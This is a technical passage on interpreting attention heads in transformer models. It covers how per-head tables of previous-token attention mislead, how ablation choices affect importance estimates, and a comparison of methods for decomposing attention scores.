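Previous-token attention in this model shows two ways a table for one head can mislead. The table for L1H1 mixes previous-token attention with attention to boundaries, so some of its entries are unrelated to the behaviour the head is named for. The table also omits what other heads contribute to that behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that one head gives the previous token 60 percent of its attention and three others give it 20 percent each. If each head adds to the correct logit in proportion to this attention, up to 1 at full attention, the four heads add 1.2 in total, and the strongest supplies only half of that.

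A weak pattern may therefore matter if it recurs across a layer. Before dismissing a small value as noise, the analyst should compute the same statistic, such as the average score at distance 1 or the strength of the diagonal, for every head in the layer. Because each head applies its own softmax, the analyst can add the heads' effects on the logits but not their query-key tables.

Ablating only L1H1 would leave the other heads' previous-token attention in place, so a small effect wouldn't show that the behaviour is unimportant. Ablating all these heads together would give a better estimate of its importance, but would also remove everything else they do. Removing a single weight component from all heads is more selective, which is the main practical advantage of the decomposition.

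### Choosing between the options

| What goes into the score | Does it need data? | Does it sum exactly to the score? | Has anyone tested it by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | No, unless they are averaged activations | No, the context terms are missing | Yes, with mixed results for head 10.7 |
| Outputs of earlier heads | No | Only if every earlier component is included | Yes, for name movers that feed head 10.7 |
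| Singular vectors | Only to see which directions a head uses | Yes | Yes, mostly on sentences about two people |
| Autoencoder features | Yes, to train the dictionary and measure activity | Only with the constant and error terms | Yes, on selected prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Weight pieces | Yes, to train the decomposition | Yes, with the remainder included | Yes, in one model with 67 million parameters |

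All these sums break down the score before softmax, so explaining an attention weight also requires the scores of the competing tokens. Exact sums are easy to construct. The 64 dimensions of a head's queries and keys split its score into 64 terms that add up exactly, and so does any rotation of those dimensions. An exact sum guarantees that nothing is missing, but only interventions can give evidence that the individual terms are meaningful.

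It is sensible to start with the methods that take the least work. A singular value decomposition takes seconds per head, and a few hundred passages are enough to show how many directions the head uses. If one earlier head writes most of the signal along those directions, the next step is a composition table. Features are worth the extra work when the important directions have no clear relation to tokens, especially in the middle layers and where a suitable dictionary already exists. Decomposing the weights requires training on the whole model, so for now it is most practical in small models where several heads appear to share a behaviour.
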